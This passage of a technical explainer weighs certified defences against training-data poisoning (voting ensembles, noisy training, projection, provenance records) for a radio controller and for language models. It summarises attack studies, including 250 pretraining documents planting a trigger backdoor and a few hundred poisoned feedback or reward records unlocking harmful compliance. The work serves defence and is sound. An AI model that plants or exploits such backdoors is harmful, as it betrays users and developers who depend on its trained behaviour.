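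The limit on false records is even harder to justify. Nobody can count false records without recognising them, and a developer who could recognise them would delete them, so the limit is usually an assumption. Papers on attacks make similar assumptions about the attacker's access. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which poisons the human preferences used to train image generators, calls the attacker's access to the crowd workers "a stated premise of our threat model, not a verifiable fact".

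The attacker chooses the trigger, so nobody can guarantee its direction. However, a developer may know which inputs an attacker can reach. If the attacker can reach only one of the radio controller's eight measured quantities, the developer can calculate the largest fraction of any such trigger's length that the projection would keep. If that fraction is zero, the theorem's assumption about the trigger holds. A zero is unlikely for a measurement that the policy needs, because clean readings of that measurement vary and the projection keeps the directions of greatest variation.

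Finally, the environment may change after deployment. Uddin and colleagues used recordings from a single scenario labelled "static", and moving users could produce variation in directions that the projection discards. COPA's action certificates remain valid after such a change because they depend only on votes at the current observation. The privacy inequality of Liu and colleagues also still holds, but the developer has to measure the average return again in the new environment. For COPA's reward certificate, the developer has to run a new tree search.

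### A few hundred documents at any scale

The budget a developer needs depends on how many false records an attack requires, and the most systematic evidence on this comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

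In one study, researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

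The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect.

Percentages are misleading because the same 250 poisoned documents make up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-weight model but only 0.00016% for a 13-billion-weight one. A guarantee that tolerates 0.001% would cover the attack on the larger model but not on the smaller one. Percentages also make large models look harder to attack than they are. Poisoning 0.1% of the larger model's text would take about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, but 250 are enough.

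Souly and colleagues studied pretraining, which involves no rewards or actions, and did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In a separate test, a backdoor that switched the model's language gradually weakened during further clean training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models. The experiment therefore does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

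### Poisoned feedback and rewards

Language-model developers also use reinforcement learning, often *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In RLHF, annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers train a *reward model* to predict the annotators' choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) is an early study of backdoors in this process. The attacker is an annotator who rewards harmful answers when a secret word appears in the request. Falsifying 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 records, lowered the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the word was present. Getting the backdoor into the finished language model took about 5%, or some 2,100 records. A smaller share was enough when training lasted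 longer or the attack concentrated on one harmful topic.

Later papers report smaller shares for other methods. According to *SAFER* (2025), 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a backdoor through *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. *GREAT* (2025) gives 1 to 5% for earlier attacks on RLHF. Without the dataset sizes, a developer can't convert these percentages into a number of records to guard against. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports a rough count instead. An ordinary user who submitted prompts and rated the answers measurably changed the model with a few hundred examples, even when they were mixed with honest feedback.

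Some developers replace human feedback with *verifiable rewards*, which come from a program that checks the answers to mathematics or coding problems. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026; not the PolicyCleanse group) found in *Backdoors in RLVR* that this training is also vulnerable to backdoors. They added 200 poisoned problems to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000. Across five models, harmful requests with the trigger succeeded 60 to 76% of the time, compared with 9 to 25% before training. Accuracy and behaviour without the trigger stayed close to those of cleanly trained models.

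The size of the training set made little difference as long as the number of poisoned problems stayed the same. Training on the poisoned problems alone was about as effective as mixing them with clean ones. The trigger is a long set of instructions, though, so it is easier to spot than a single word.

| Training stage | Poisoned records | Effect with the trigger | Did the clean data vary in size? |
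|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (Souly and colleagues) | 250 documents | Gibberish at every model size | Yes |
| Verifiable rewards (Guo and colleagues) | 200 problems | 60–76% of harmful requests succeed | Yes |
| Reward model only (Rando and Tramèr) | 212 comparisons | Accuracy falls from 75% to 44% | No |
| Reward model and language model (Rando and Tramèr) | About 2,100 comparisons | The backdoor survives both stages | No |

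Rando and Tramèr used only one dataset, so their results can't show whether an attack on RLHF needs a fixed number of poisoned samples or a fixed share of the training data. In a direct comparison, Guo and colleagues also found RLHF the hardest route for an attack, while an attack through ordinary supervised fine-tuning needed only about 50 samples.

Preference data can resist a much larger attack. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), falsifying 10% of the DPO comparisons gave a success rate of 30% in one model and 7% in another. So the figure of 200 doesn't apply everywhere, and it would be dangerous to treat it as a limit, since a better attack could need fewer.

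There is less evidence of this kind for game-playing and robot policies. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a 2026 conference paper, studies developers who train their agent alongside policies from third parties. An attacker who supplies one of these policies can poison the data just by acting in the environment. When 3% of the data was corrupted, the attack's peak success rate was above 90% and the victim's return fell by 80%.

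### The cost for a small controller

Uddin and colleagues' radio controller needs about as little computation and memory as a developer could hope for. Its neural network has 160 inputs, layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and two outputs, which makes 28,994 weights and biases. A decision takes 28,800 multiplications. Fifty such policies would fit in about 6 megabytes. A processor that does a billion multiplications per second could compute their votes in 1.4 milliseconds, and the radio network allows at least 10 milliseconds per decision.

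Training data are a tighter constraint than computing power. Uddin and colleagues had about 11,500 windows of telemetry for training, so each of 50 policies would get about 230. The windows also overlap: each holds the last 20 readings, so a single false reading can appear in up to 20 windows. If COPA's hash scattered those windows across the parts, two false readings could corrupt 40 policies, while even a unanimous vote tolerates at most 25 corrupted policies. The developer would have to assign whole stretches of recording to each part, with gaps between stretches, and count false stretches instead of false windows.

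Training with noise avoids the split. It still takes 50 policies to estimate the vote shares, but that is practical for a network this small. The main drawback is lost reward. In Liu and colleagues' tests at a noise multiplier of 2, the loss ranged from 10% for the running robot to 74% for C51 in Breakout. Uddin and colleagues didn't try noisy training, so the loss for their controller is unknown.

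The projection adds only 6,400 multiplications to each decision. Smoothing with 10,000 noisy copies would take 0.29 seconds on the same processor, which is too slow for the fastest control loops.

### The cost for a language model

The language-model example is a model with 7 billion weights, trained on the 8,000 mathematics problems that Guo and colleagues used. Their training makes five passes through the problems, generates eight answers to each one on every pass, and updates the model after every 256 problems. This gives 320,000 answers and about 156 updates.

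Splitting the set 50 ways leaves 160 problems per model, less than one batch. Five passes would give each model about three updates, which is unlikely to teach it much. Giving every model the full 156 updates would require generating 16 million answers, and each model would train on each of its problems 250 times.

| | Radio controller | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in one policy | 28,994 | 7 billion |
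| Memory for the weights of 50 policies | 6 megabytes | 700 gigabytes |
| Training records per policy after a 50-way split | About 230 windows | 160 problems |
| Length of the noise, relative to the largest possible combined push of a batch | 11 times | 650 times |

The 700 gigabytes assume two bytes per weight and would need nine 80-gigabyte graphics cards. If the models vote on every word fragment, each fragment also takes 50 times as much computation. The developer could save memory by fine-tuning a small set of extra weights for each voter and sharing the rest, but the voters would then share any backdoor in the pretrained model. A certificate for the reinforcement-learning stage covers a certain number of false problems in that stage, but not 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining text.

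The last row of the table describes training with a noise multiplier of 2 and batches of 32 and 256 records. Every weight gets its own noise, so the total noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. Bringing the language model's ratio down to the controller's would require batches of about 15,700 problems, nearly twice the training set. The ratio overstates the harm, because much of the noise may fall in directions that hardly affect the answers. Still, it shows why a noise level that suits a small policy may not suit a large one.

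The gain from training can also be small. Reinforcement learning on the clean problems raised the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model from 61.1% to 64.7%. A defence that lowered the final accuracy by 6% would cancel that entire gain, although a 6% loss would be a good result for a game-playing policy trained from scratch.

### Certified budgets and known attacks

The attack on verifiable rewards used 200 poisoned problems, eight times the most that a 50-way vote can certify. Voting would probably still stop this attack, because if corrupting one model takes about 200 problems, corrupting a majority of 26 would take about 5,200. The certificate is limited to 25 because it must hold even if a single poisoned problem is enough to corrupt a model.

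The calculation depends on the assumption that a model trained on 160 clean problems needs as many poisoned problems to be backdoored as a model trained on 8,000. The finding that the amount of clean data hardly matters supports this assumption, but no theorem proves it, and an attacker may find a way to use fewer poisoned problems.

In theory, adding noise during training could limit the effect of 200 poisoned records. In the earlier example with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001 per record, 200 changes give a total ε of 2 and a total δ of about 0.006. If 1% of cleanly trained models would obey a particular trigger, at most 8% of the poisoned ones would. This would be a useful guarantee against a backdoor, but experiments so far haven't shown whether a language model could still learn with that much noise.

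In the theory of learning from corrupted preferences, the limit on corruption is expressed as a share of the data. If an attack needs only a fixed number of corrupted records, collecting more clean comparisons reduces that share and tightens the bound on the average shortfall without weakening the backdoor.

Voting is also hard to apply to a language-model agent, which acts by writing commands and messages. Fifty models may choose the same action but word it in 50 different ways, leaving no majority. Ghitu and Wicker's certificates cover a language model's text, but not the result of a long series of actions that change the agent's surroundings. A developer could get clearer votes by restricting the agent to a short menu, such as approving or refusing a payment, but the agent would lose most of its flexibility.

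### Tests on robots and networks

Backdoor attacks have been tested on more realistic systems than certified defences have. Rathbun and colleagues caused a collision between small wheeled robots with what they describe as the first backdoor attack on a policy to carry over from a simulator to real hardware. According to Uddin and colleagues, *How to Poison an xApp* (Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues, 2025) showed that backdoors are feasible on a real radio-network testbed.

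Uddin and colleagues tested the projection on recorded telemetry and left testing on a live network to future work. The experiments with voting and noisy training described earlier used games and simulated vehicles or bodies. The researchers planted all the backdoors in these studies themselves, so the results show what is possible but not how often deployed policies contain a backdoor.

### Records of origin and control of access

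A developer can sometimes replace an assumption that nobody can check with one that somebody can. The most useful change may be to count dishonest contributors instead of corrupted records. If COPA assigned data to its 50 parts by contributor identity, one dishonest contributor could corrupt only one policy, however many records they supplied. A unanimous vote would then tolerate 25 dishonest contributors, and the proof would stay the same. Replacing a contributor's data would also count as one change instead of two, because the new data would go to the same part.

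If each annotator supplied 200 comparisons, the 2,100 false ones in Rando and Tramèr's attack would take about 11 annotators. A vote of 36 to 14 tolerates that many. Guarantees from training with noise can also count annotators instead of comparisons, since Liu and colleagues adapted their trajectory method from one that protects all of a person's data at once. In both cases the developer has to keep a reliable record of who supplied what, and make it hard to open many accounts under false names. This is easier with paid annotators, who have contracts and bank details, than with anonymous users of a chat service, who may have neither.

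A developer can also store a cryptographic fingerprint of each trajectory when collecting it. Any later edit changes the fingerprint, so attackers cannot alter stored records without being detected. Fingerprints do not help detect trajectories that were already false when they arrived, but the developer could then train for that attack alone, instead of choosing between Liu and colleagues' two certificates without knowing which kind of attack to expect.

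Restricting who can write to the training machine addresses the break-in that SleeperNets requires. It doesn't help against a compromised library or simulator, since the developer has given that software permission to run. Using independent software for different policies would help more. If a developer split the 50 policies as evenly as possible among three unrelated sets of software, a backdoor in one set could corrupt at most 17 of them. When the other 33 agree, they outvote the corrupted policies, and the majority would hold even if seven more were corrupted.

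Someone who buys a voting ensemble of policies from an outside firm could have an auditor retrain some of them. COPA requires deterministic training, so the same data and software should reproduce the same weights. If the firm had tampered with 26 of 50 policies, retraining five at random would have a 98% chance of exposing at least one. The auditor would need the training data and a trustworthy copy of the software, and the check would not detect false records in the data.

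A digital signature on a single downloaded policy confirms who published it. This stops an impostor from passing off an altered copy as the original, but a dishonest supplier can still sign a backdoored policy. The buyer can still control the policy's inputs. If the radio network authenticates its telemetry, an outsider cannot add a trigger to the readings on their way to the controller. The outsider could still cause real interference, which the instruments would measure correctly.
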